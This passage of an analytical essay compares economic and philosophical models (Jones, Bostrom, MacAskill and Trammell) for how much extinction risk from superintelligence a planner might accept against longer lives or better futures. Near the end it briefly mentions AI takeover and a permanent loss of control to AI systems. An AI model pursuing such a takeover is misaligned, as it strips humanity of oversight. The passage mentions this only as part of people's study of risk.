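If the AI doesn't change mortality, r₁ equals r₀ at every discount rate, and the cutoff is K, which shrinks towards zero as people become more patient. If the AI lowers mortality, the ratio r₁/r₀ reverses this result, and the cutoff rises with patience. The gap between the two rates stays at half a percentage point as both fall, so r₁ approaches zero first. As it does, the value of the future with the AI grows without limit, while the value of the future without it stays finite. With γ = 3, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 27% to 91%.

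The 91% depends heavily on Jones's choice of a rate just short of the point where welfare becomes infinite. It also depends on population growth. The model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point.

Jones uses a simpler world to show that population growth isn't essential for a patient planner to accept a large extinction risk in exchange for longer lives. The same number of people, N, are born each year, each lives for exactly LE years, every year of life has utility u(c), and the planner doesn't discount. Once the population has settled down, expected welfare is (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c). Doubling LE doubles the number of people alive at any time, and with it total welfare, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50%, but no more than that without ever-faster population growth.

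### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom reaches a much higher figure with a simpler calculation. His go/no-go model leaves out consumption, discounting and births, and counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live. The choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. (His later models also ask when to launch.)

Without superintelligence, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from external causes, and someone who faced that rate forever would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability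 x, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turned out to be hard to treat, the comparison would be between 40 years and 60, and the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom's general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

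x < 1 − q0·m1 / (q1·m0).

Here m0 is the yearly probability of death before the launch and m1 is the yearly probability after a successful one. The weights q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. With a constant yearly hazard m, life expectancy is 1/m, so a person can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years without superintelligence and q1/m1 after a successful launch. The rule is therefore 1 − U0/U1 again, with quality-adjusted years as the utility. If each year of life became twice as good, the 33% cutoff would rise to 67%, but the 97% cutoff would rise only to 98.6%.

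Modest changes to the lifespans hardly affect the 97% cutoff. It is 96% if people have 50 years left instead of 40, and 94% if life expectancy rises to 700 years instead of 1,400. Discounting future years at 3% annually, the medium rate in Bostrom's later models, lowers the cutoff much further, to 44%. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33. Most of the difference between 44% and 97% comes from distant centuries, which many people would find hard to imagine or value.

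### What the 97% means

Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He later added that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. The model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching increases life expectancy at risks up to that level. It doesn't account for how the benefits are distributed or for the possibility that extra years become less valuable as life gets longer.

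Some readers' confusion is understandable, since the paper's own tables of these cutoffs are titled "Acceptable AI-risk". The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, if challenged, describe the conclusion as a mere calculation. Bostrom has conceded to another critic that people may well quote the paper in this way.

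Bostrom notes in a footnote to the paper that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would approve of the second, so life expectancy alone doesn't determine whether a launch is acceptable. When a critic pointed this out, Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to judge deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good. He also noted that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasonable, but they appeal to values that life expectancy leaves out.

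Getting from the calculation to a decision therefore takes further premises:

1. Only the interests of people who already exist count.
2. The value of a life is proportional to its length and quality, so 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40.
3. A year of life counts equally whoever gets it.
4. People's interests lie in their own years of life, not in what happens to their children or to the world.
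5. People now alive have about 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it.

Bostrom discusses objections to all of these, and his later models relax some of them.

### People who already exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effect on people who already exist, while on an impersonal view the lives of people who may come to exist also count. On the person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because everyone alive loses the rest of their life, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss because people who never exist cannot suffer it.

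Philosophers have long regarded the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in 1984, as the most serious objection to person-affecting views. Suppose someone can create either a person with a barely good life or a different person with a wonderful one. If she creates the first, that person can't complain, because he would otherwise not have existed, and the second person never exists to complain. Person-affecting views therefore seem to permit the worse choice. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* observes that a growing number of philosophers accept this verdict, while others have built "wide" person-affecting views that avoid it. The article then uses the same problem to pose a new dilemma for both groups, so the objection still matters. It bears on AI only indirectly, though, because it concerns which people to create, and a view could handle that well while still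 finding no loss in creating nobody.

A more direct objection is that every earlier generation could have reasoned the same way. If people in 1800 had believed that a procedure had a 5% chance of giving them 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of ending humanity, the model would have favored using it. A strict defender of the premise can reply that this would have been the right choice for them. But everyone now weighing the argument is alive because earlier generations didn't take such a gamble, which makes it harder to give the interests of later people no weight.

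Häggström finds the restriction especially striking in Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish concern for the very long-run future. Bostrom has told other critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible, complicated view, and that analysing the parts separately is useful. He also argues that governments come closer to benefiting their living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever exist, since they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive now.

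That is probably a fair description of governments, but it compares two extremes. A government can care much less about future people than about present ones and still regard the end of humanity as worse than the deaths of its citizens. (How much the cutoff then falls depends on how much value the long-run future could contain.)

### Whether 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone who valued life-years in proportion to their number would be indifferent. He therefore also considers a utility function in which each additional quality-adjusted year adds less value than the last, as additional consumption does under CRRA utility. He takes the function's coefficient, 0.26, from health economics studies of how people value length of life.

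With no discounting, that curvature makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40. The cutoff falls from 97% to 93%, and the cutoff for living 60 years instead of 40 falls from 33% to 26%. Someone with this utility function would reject the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double her lifespan. Probably few people would accept that risk. The coefficient also comes from choices about lives of ordinary length, so applying it to 1,400 years is the same sort of extrapolation as using small risks of death to value a 55-fold rise in consumption.

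Jones's point about units also depends on how additional years of life are valued. Lower mortality avoids diminishing returns in his model because he adds up welfare year by year, and a person's 150th year counts as much as her 30th, apart from discounting. If additional years are worth less the longer someone lives, there can again be a ceiling on the risk she would accept. Someone who thought that no lifespan could be worth more than three times her remaining 40 years would never accept a risk above two thirds.

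Bostrom calls the strictest version of this idea the "full cup" view. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. Superintelligence would then benefit a 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 only by improving the years she already expects to live. Her cutoff for acceptable risk would be 50% if life became twice as good and zero if it stayed the same.

He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which successful AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly valued staying alive, although the question concerned one more year, not several centuries. Their answers also weaken the part of the case for accepting risk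 that rests on better health. Someone who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health values a healthy year at most about 9% more than a sick one. That gives little support to models in which better health makes life twice as good.

### Priority to the worse off

The go/no-go model averages everyone's remaining years, but some people have far more years to lose than others. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, someone with five years left would gain from the launch at any risk below 80%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only at risks below 25%. Bostrom argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worse off, a position called prioritarianism, should accept more risk or launch sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

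Bostrom's argument depends partly on who counts as worse off. Giving extra weight to people with few years left favors the old and strengthens the case for launching, while giving it to people who haven't yet lived long favors the young and weakens the case. Bostrom doubts that having lived fewer years makes someone worse off. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill both of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which treats the two as equals. In rich countries, that standard on balance gives the young less weight, because future medical progress should give them longer total lives. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result unclear.

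This case for speed assumes that the worse off would receive the treatments. Bostrom sets aside which countries and people would benefit most, but this affects even the simple average. If only a tenth of people got 1,400 years and everyone else kept 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the cutoff would be 77%. If only one person in a hundred got 1,400 years, the cutoff would be 25%. The people left out would gain no years, so for them any risk would be too high. A prioritarian who expected the poor to be left out should oppose a launch even if it looked good on average.

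### What living people want

Even if only existing people count, they may care about more than living long themselves. Bostrom considers their concern for relatives. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, but her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake. He concludes that these concerns roughly cancel out.

Concern for the world after one's death has no such counterweight. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as w additional years of her own life. She gets this benefit if nobody launches superintelligence and also if the launch succeeds, so it adds to both outcomes, and her cutoff becomes

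(1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + w).

If w is 40, as much as all her remaining life today, the cutoff is still 94%. A w of 1,400 lowers it to 49%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, a w of 40 would lower the cutoff from 33% to 20%. An ordinary concern for posterity therefore lowers the cutoff considerably when the gain in longevity is modest, but only a very strong concern does so when the prospect is 1,400 years. Bostrom has agreed that a fuller analysis should include the desire for the world not to end, but he left that analysis for later work.

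Häggström argues that Bostrom should count people's preferences rather than their well-being. He expects that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this, and Bostrom notes in the paper that people's stated preferences may rest on different beliefs about AI or on mistakes about their own interests. Häggström answers that overriding their preferences for these reasons would be paternalism, which he rejects when the risk is that everyone dies.

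He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that the patient in his surgery analogy makes the final decision, and that analysing the risks can help whoever has to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy doesn't hold for consent, because a patient can avoid the risks of an operation by refusing it, and people who refused a launch would still be exposed to its risks.

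### Living longer without superintelligence

In the model, the whole gain from 40 years to 1,400 comes from superintelligence. Medicine might achieve some of it anyway, perhaps with the help of less capable AI. Let p be the probability that medicine would give people now alive the same 1,400 years without a launch. Not launching is then worth 40 · (1 − p) + 1,400 · p years, and the cutoff becomes 97% · (1 − p). The cutoff is 87% if p is 10% and 49% if p is 50%. If p were 100%, superintelligence would add no years, and only a better quality of life could justify any risk.

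Bostrom doubts that mortality will fall quickly without superintelligence, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and reach billions of people. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. He also examines the case where mortality falls to the same low level before launch, and finds that it favours a longer delay, especially for people who discount the future little. But he doesn't estimate how likely this case is, and the go/no-go model in effect sets p to zero.

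If people became confident that a breakthrough within five years would sharply slow ageing, their life expectancy without superintelligence would rise at once, and they would have more to lose by gambling on superintelligence. Cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later, would enter the calculation in the same way. Bostrom thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that present methods preserve people well enough, but very few people sign up for cryonics, so it adds almost nothing to p for the average person.

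## Weighing survival against the value of the long-run future

The life-expectancy models leave out everyone who has not yet been born. On an impersonal view, those people's lives make up most of the value that extinction would destroy. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 more people could live on it. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

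In 2003, Bostrom used this kind of arithmetic to argue that an impartial utilitarian should care more about whether humanity settles the stars than about how fast technology advances. By a conservative estimate, the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 people, so every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause today would last for years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of it. Lowering the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point is as bad as delaying it by 10 million years.

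The planner should therefore accept a ten-year delay if it cuts the risk by more than about 1 in 100 million. Ten years is a quarter of the average person's remaining life in Bostrom's go/no-go model, but here it is a negligible fraction of the future being valued. Jones's patient planner refuses to gamble on faster growth for much the same reason. Neither argument holds if waiting would mean never reaching the good future.

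### When only survival counts

Bostrom later turned his conclusion into a rule called Maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Because no option eliminates the risk of extinction, a follower of maximin would plan as if extinction were imminent, which Bostrom takes to mean enjoying the present.

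Maximizing expected utility doesn't generally mean following Maxipok. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with catastrophe at zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper from the research organization Forethought, compares an action x with a baseline b in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The gain in expected value has two parts:

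(P_x − P_b) · K_b + P_x · (K_x − K_b).

The first part comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and the second from changing how good the future is without one. Maxipok leaves out the second part. This omission does no harm if all futures without a catastrophe are about equally good, or if they differ only in ways that nobody today can influence.

In the paper's example of how Maxipok can fail, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in more authoritarian rule, making the future 5% worse at all times. If the undiminished future is worth 1, the first part of the formula is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Maxipok recommends the world government even though it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

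One could defend Maxipok by arguing that, whatever anyone does, futures fall into two tight clusters, one worth almost nothing and one worth a great deal. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. The paper responds with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might take steps never to learn it. Dichotomy might also hold if value had an upper limit that any decent future nearly reached. This limit would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to get close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close already. Even if goodness has a limit, badness doesn't seem to, so some surviving futures could still be far worse than others.

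The paper also argues that groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, which could leave the total value anywhere between the two clusters. This argument is more convincing for a few large groups than for many small ones. If thousands of independent groups each took a share, the good and bad uses might average out, and most surviving futures would be worth about the same.

Someone could instead accept that futures differ greatly but deny that present choices affect which one happens, because the effects of laws, wars and dictatorships fade. The paper replies that advanced AI might stop them from fading. A digital system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against stored originals. Star systems may also be so easy to defend that the first division of space becomes permanent. The paper estimates, by judgment rather than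 measurement, that some such lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

These arguments refute a strict version of Maxipok, on which any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at preventing existential catastrophe. Bostrom's rule of thumb can tolerate exceptions, but a more modest criticism still applies to it. Beckstead (2013) argues in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that Bostrom's reasoning shows how much humanity's long-term potential matters, but doesn't single out existential risk among the things that affect that potential. This seems right, because the astronomical numbers multiply both parts of the formula.

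### The S×F model

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as making survival more likely. He and Trammell derive the underlying model in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to those essays. They define value as the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction has a value of 0, and a "best feasible future", defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well one thinks things could go, has a value of 1.

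The derivation takes five steps:

1. Divide the expected value of an action into value before 2100 and value after it, and ignore the value before 2100. Longtermists, who think that nearly all expected value lies in the far future, should find this a small loss.
2. Divide the remaining value by whether humanity survives this century. Not surviving counts as zero, which leaves the probability of survival times the value of the future given survival.
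3. Divide that value by whether civilization also survives for a much longer period, such as the next billion years. Futures that fail in this later period count as roughly zero, since they lose nearly everything.
4. Assume that no present action changes the probability of later survival. This probability then multiplies every option equally, so it drops out.
5. Extend "not surviving" from extinction to any event that all but guarantees a future of near-zero value, and still count such futures as zero.

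This leaves S × F. S, or Surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without such an event. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future given survival both now and later. In the notation of the two-state formula, S is 1 − π, F is u_N, and u_C is zero.

The fourth step isn't strictly true, as MacAskill and Trammell admit. They think correcting it would help their case, because protecting later centuries probably has more in common with improving the future than with preventing a catastrophe now. The first step makes more difference, since it counts people alive today only for their effects on what comes later. MacAskill says that obligations to present people generally favor work on survival, but the model leaves these obligations out.

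### Eight times and 36 times

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which gives the future an expected value of 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point increases this to 0.081, and raising F by one point increases it to 0.088. A point of F is therefore worth 8 times as much as a point of S.

They prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in how far S and F fall short of their maximums. S is 20 points short and F is 90 points short. Cutting the shortfall in S by 1% adds 0.2 points to S and 0.0002 to the value of the future. Cutting the shortfall in F by 1% adds 0.9 points to F and 0.0072 to the value of the future, which is 36 times as much. The ratio is the same if the whole shortfall is removed, since perfect safety would add 0.02 and perfect flourishing would add 0.72. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as perfect safety.

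| S | F | Value of one point of F, relative to one point of S | Value of a 1% cut in F's shortfall, relative to S's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

Both ratios are above 1 whenever S exceeds F. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the essays, MacAskill warns that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. With F at 10%, that means a chance of catastrophe above 90%. One reader objected that nobody who has studied AI alignment in detail could put the chance of disaster below 10%, but even a 50% chance would give ratios of 5 and 9.

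MacAskill and Trammell settle on a ratio of around 100 for the second comparison, given their uncertainty about S and F. MacAskill adds that the expected ratio may exceed one's median estimate, because some possible ratios are so extreme. But expected utility depends on the average gains, not the average ratio. If someone gives equal credence to the first, third and fourth rows of the table, her median ratio is 361 and her average ratio is nearly 3,400. Yet she should expect perfect flourishing to add 0.74 and perfect safety to add 0.06, a ratio of about 12. Most of the expected value of safety comes from the first row, because survival is worth most when surviving futures are good.

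The ratios also depend on which future is defined as 100%. If it were a future half as valuable as the one at the 99.99th percentile, F would be 20% instead of 10%, and the ratios would fall from 8 and 36 to 4 and 16, though nothing in the world would have changed. The ratios are therefore a poor guide to how much more important one problem is than the other.

The trade-off in a particular action doesn't have this defect. If an action would raise F from 10% to 11%, it would be worth taking as long as S stayed above 0.08/0.11, or 72.7%, and this threshold is the same if the scale makes these values of F 20% and 22%. Making the surviving futures a tenth better therefore justifies raising the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 27.3%. If the catastrophe is extinction, that increase means nearly 600 million more expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, which the derivation left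 out in its first step.

A larger improvement would justify a much larger gamble. If humanity were certain to survive with a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, the planner should accept up to a 90% risk of extinction for a chance at the best one. Counting future people therefore doesn't guarantee caution. The planner in Bostrom's 2003 paper is cautious because she expects to get the same future later. If she thought that waiting would lock in a mediocre future, she could accept almost as much risk as a planner who counts only the life-years of people now alive.

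### Estimating F

The case for a low F is that a near-best future is a narrow target and people are unlikely to aim at it successfully. MacAskill compares today's rich countries to Cockaigne, the medieval fantasy land of plenty. A medieval peasant might have thought we live there, but we can see how far from perfect our societies are. MacAskill suspects that what we would call utopia could also contain only a small fraction of what is possible.

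Estimating that fraction requires comparing ordinary good lives with the best possible use of the same resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* looks for evidence in human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure behaves similarly. The paper takes no position on whether the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. Human experience is also weak evidence about minds that don't yet exist.

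Preferences between gambles can also be used to estimate F, as in the example of the traveller choosing between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion free and wonderfully happy people, and rejects trading a guarantee of this future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. On the S×F scale, this choice implies that the utopia is worth at least 0.1% as much as the best feasible future. Refusing the gamble at even odds would imply at least 50%. Many people probably would refuse, and if such a utopia were a typical surviving future, their preferences would imply an F far above 10%. MacAskill could reply that people can't imagine how good the best futures are, but then their intuitions would give little support to a low F either.

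### Worlds that need saving

S × F treats the two factors as separate numbers, but the same conditions may affect both. Trammell argued in 2018 that a world that needs saving from catastrophe probably has other problems too. In that case, the futures that an intervention saves are worse than the average surviving future.

The *Supplement* illustrates this with two equally likely kinds of world. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run one, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are the familiar 10% and 20%. Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our intervention. The badly run world was 19 times as likely to produce one, so the probability that we live in it rises from 50% to 95%. Expected F falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what it seemed. MacAskill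 and Trammell add that if high-risk worlds also tend to produce vast suffering, saving them could be bad on balance.

The correlation also changes the total. Well-run worlds survive more often, so they make up 61% of the surviving worlds, which raises the expected value of F given survival from 10% to 12%. Removing all the risk would raise the value of the future from 0.0962 to 0.1, a gain of 0.0038 instead of the 0.02 calculated earlier. Perfect flourishing would then be worth about 185 times as much as perfect safety.

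This assumes that an intervention is equally good at stopping catastrophes in well-run and badly run worlds. A treaty that depended on competent governments might prevent half of the catastrophes in well-run worlds but only one in 40 in badly run worlds. Its successes would then be split almost evenly between the two, and expected F after a success would be about 10%. The full discount therefore applies to a technical safeguard that works however badly people behave, but the discount is much smaller for a safeguard that needs their cooperation.

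The correlation could also run in the opposite direction. MacAskill and Trammell give the example of algorithmic efficiency. If the best possible algorithms get a lot out of each unit of computation, AI may reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which makes takeover more likely. But a civilization with the same algorithms could also produce more value from its resources, so preventing a takeover would be evidence that we live in a world with an unusually valuable future. They think this effect is weaker than the first because they aren't sure how strong either link is, but they call the question debatable.

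A reader of the launch post proposed competition as a more important example. Rivalry between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, and it also drives AI risk. A world under a single ruler might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. If the *Supplement*'s figures for F were swapped, with 19% in the risky world and 1% in the safe one, learning of an averted catastrophe would raise expected F from 10% to 18.1%. MacAskill agreed with much of the historical claim but thought it an unclear guide to the future. He also doubted that today's competitive societies are so good, given how they treat animals and existential risks. The world-government example in *Beyond Existential Risk* also combines less risk with a worse future, so the negative correlation can't be assumed.

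### What effort can change

An action that changes S and F by small amounts ΔS and ΔF adds about F · ΔS + S · ΔF to the value of the future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, effort is better spent on survival when it would raise S by more than 8 times as many percentage points as it would raise F. Knowing how far S and F fall short of 100% is therefore not enough to decide between them, and MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view.

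The *Supplement* guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel out. Taken literally, these guesses would leave the hundredfold difference in scale intact. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that flourishing is at least comparable in priority to survival, which is more sensible than multiplying three such rough guesses.

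The guesses aren't independent, either. At $10 million per statistical life, Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. There is no comparable demand for making good use of distant stars. The lack of demand helps explain why work on flourishing is neglected, but it also makes progress harder. Some people may even oppose the work. Those who profit from AI systems, for example, may resist giving them rights. Rules on AI rights and space settlement also often need international agreement, whereas a single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or fund alignment research.

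MacAskill and Trammell mainly reply that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, including to them, and that dozens of organizations now do it. Early research and new organizations made the difference, and MacAskill and Trammell expect the same for work on flourishing. The precedent is encouraging, although such examples are easier to find after they have succeeded. That progress also took years, and they accept that a new field may mature too late to matter if superintelligence arrives soon.

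Many actions change both S and F. Giving an AI system good values could make a takeover less likely, improve the future if humans stay in control, and make the outcome less bad if they don't. MacAskill objected in a forum comment that the term "existential risk" "blurs together two quite different ways of affecting the future". His own distinction between S and F is also awkward, because some AI takeovers count as failures to survive and others only reduce F. Where S and F can be changed separately, raising one makes gains in the other more valuable. If F rose from 10% to 20%, each percentage point of S would be worth twice as much.

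Readers of the launch post also debated whether work on survival or work on improving the future is more certain to do good. The model assumes that F is positive, but one reader argued that survival could be bad if the future contained enormous numbers of suffering digital minds, while improving the future would be good either way. Another replied that this holds for flourishing in the abstract but not for specific proposals. For example, rights for digital beings might protect them from harm but might also leave humans outnumbered and powerless. MacAskill accepted both points. A participant in an earlier *Discussion Thread* likewise thought that survival had positive value, but not robustly so, and suspected that improving the future wasn't much less tractable than preventing extinction.

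Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggested a related question for a public written discussion in March 2025: whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as reducing extinction risk. Rival governments may agree that humanity should survive while disagreeing about almost everything it should do afterwards. This gives Maxipok a practical advantage that S × F doesn't include, because a less accurate rule can do more good if more people will follow it.

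## What utility to assign to the catastrophe

Jones, Bostrom, and MacAskill and Trammell all assign the catastrophe a utility of zero, but zero means something different in each case. In Jones's models, it is the utility of being dead. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, it means having no more years to live. In the S × F model, it means that life from Earth makes no difference to the universe.

Jones calls his choice of zero for the catastrophe's utility a "free normalization", but only the number can be chosen freely, not its distance from the utilities of the other outcomes. The table uses the earlier example, in which the status quo is worth 100 and successful AI 130, and changes only the utility of the catastrophe.

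| Catastrophe utility | Loss if catastrophe replaces the status quo | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 37.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 23% |
| −100 | 200 | 13% |

A planner who faces a 20% risk would go ahead in the first two cases and hold back in the third. Adding 100 to all three utilities in the third case brings the catastrophe back to zero, the status quo to 200 and success to 230, and the cutoff is still 13%. A catastrophe utility of zero is therefore compatible with any view of how bad the catastrophe is.

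Jones uses the value of a statistical life to set the difference in utility between being alive and being dead. That value reflects how people value their own survival when everyone else lives on. Jones assigns extinction the same utility as an individual death, zero, and so assumes that extinction is as bad for each person as dying while everyone else survives.

His growth model is sensitive to this assumption. With a 1% hazard and 10% growth, the planner runs the AI until the value of a life-year rises from 6 to 10. If extinction were a third worse than the same number of separate deaths, the starting value would be 8 instead of 6. A planner with log utility would then run the AI for 20 years instead of 40, and accept an 18% risk of extinction instead of 33%. If extinction were more than two thirds worse, she would never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of her utility function.

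### Extinction and the deaths of everyone alive

Jones concedes that his planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that treating extinction as worse could lower the cutoffs. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of all individuals.

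Jones's equations treat the death of a tenth of humanity and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, even though they include later generations. They assume the population grows at a constant rate, so losing a tenth of the people alive today makes every later generation a tenth smaller. Real populations, however, have recovered from plagues and wars. If the population recovers, the death of a tenth of humanity means losing those lives and some births, while a 10% chance of extinction also means losing, in expectation, a tenth of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

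In 1984, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild. If they had the 10^16 descendants that Bostrom thinks Earth could support, the second war would end or prevent more than a million times as many lives as the first. On a strict person-affecting view, those descendants don't count, and the extra loss is the 80 million deaths.

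Counting future people doesn't require a negative utility for extinction, because the value of their lives belongs in the two outcomes where humanity survives. If that value is 100 in each, the status quo in the example is worth 200 and success 230, so the cutoff is 13% again. If it is a million, the cutoff is 0.003%, unless the AI also changes how good the long-run future is.

Some people think that many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out, even leaving future people aside. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this catastrophe aversion. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse person prefers the one whose death toll varies less. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, would rather remove a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths than a threat certain to kill 200 people.

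Most survey evidence suggests that people prefer a more catastrophic risk to a less catastrophic one. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show this preference, three show the opposite and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and only 20% thought the reverse. In another study, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing the frequency of single-death accidents to reducing the frequency of accidents that killed 300, although reducing the larger accidents would have prevented more deaths.

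These surveys are poor evidence about extinction. The choices were hypothetical, most of them involved fewer than 1,000 people, and the answers depended heavily on the framing. Rheinberger's study of road accidents implies that the badness of an accident rises with the number of deaths to the power of 0.84. Applied to all of humanity, this would make a 10% chance of extinction about 30% less bad than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Extrapolating that far isn't justified, because society survives every road accident and would not survive extinction.

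There are also principled reasons for treating the two alike. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each has the same chance of dying whether they fly together or separately, but if they fly together, almost certainly none of them will have to grieve for the others, just as nobody would be left to grieve after extinction.

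People who care about fairness can also prefer the more catastrophic risk. In one study, subjects could share a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders or give all of it to 50 of them. The expected number of deaths was 10 in both cases. All but one of the 53 subjects chose to share it, although equal, independent risks make the total death toll more variable. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that equalizing such risks conflicts with avoiding catastrophes.

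A catastrophe-averse planner may act against everyone's interests. To avoid a 10% chance that everyone dies, she might let a random 11% of people die for certain, although each person would prefer a 10% risk of death to an 11% risk. This is a good argument against adding a penalty just because deaths happen together. But it doesn't apply to later generations, who would exist if the 11% died and might never exist if the planner took the 10% risk. The case for treating extinction as worse than everyone's separate deaths therefore depends mainly on future people and on whatever living people care about beyond their own survival.

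It is hard to say how much worse extinction is. Rheinberger and Treich report that the judge Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He chose a high figure per life to reflect the horror of extinction. His figure is 2.8 times Jones's $10 million, which is more than enough to stop Jones's planner from ever using an AI with a 1% hazard. But Posner's multiple is a judgment that no study of what people pay for safety could confirm.

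### Catastrophes with survivors

Lashkari asks about existential catastrophes that don't end in death. His examples are mass unemployment from automation, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the personal and intellectual fulfillment people find in work. A permanent loss of control to AI systems could also leave people alive, whether in comfort or in misery.

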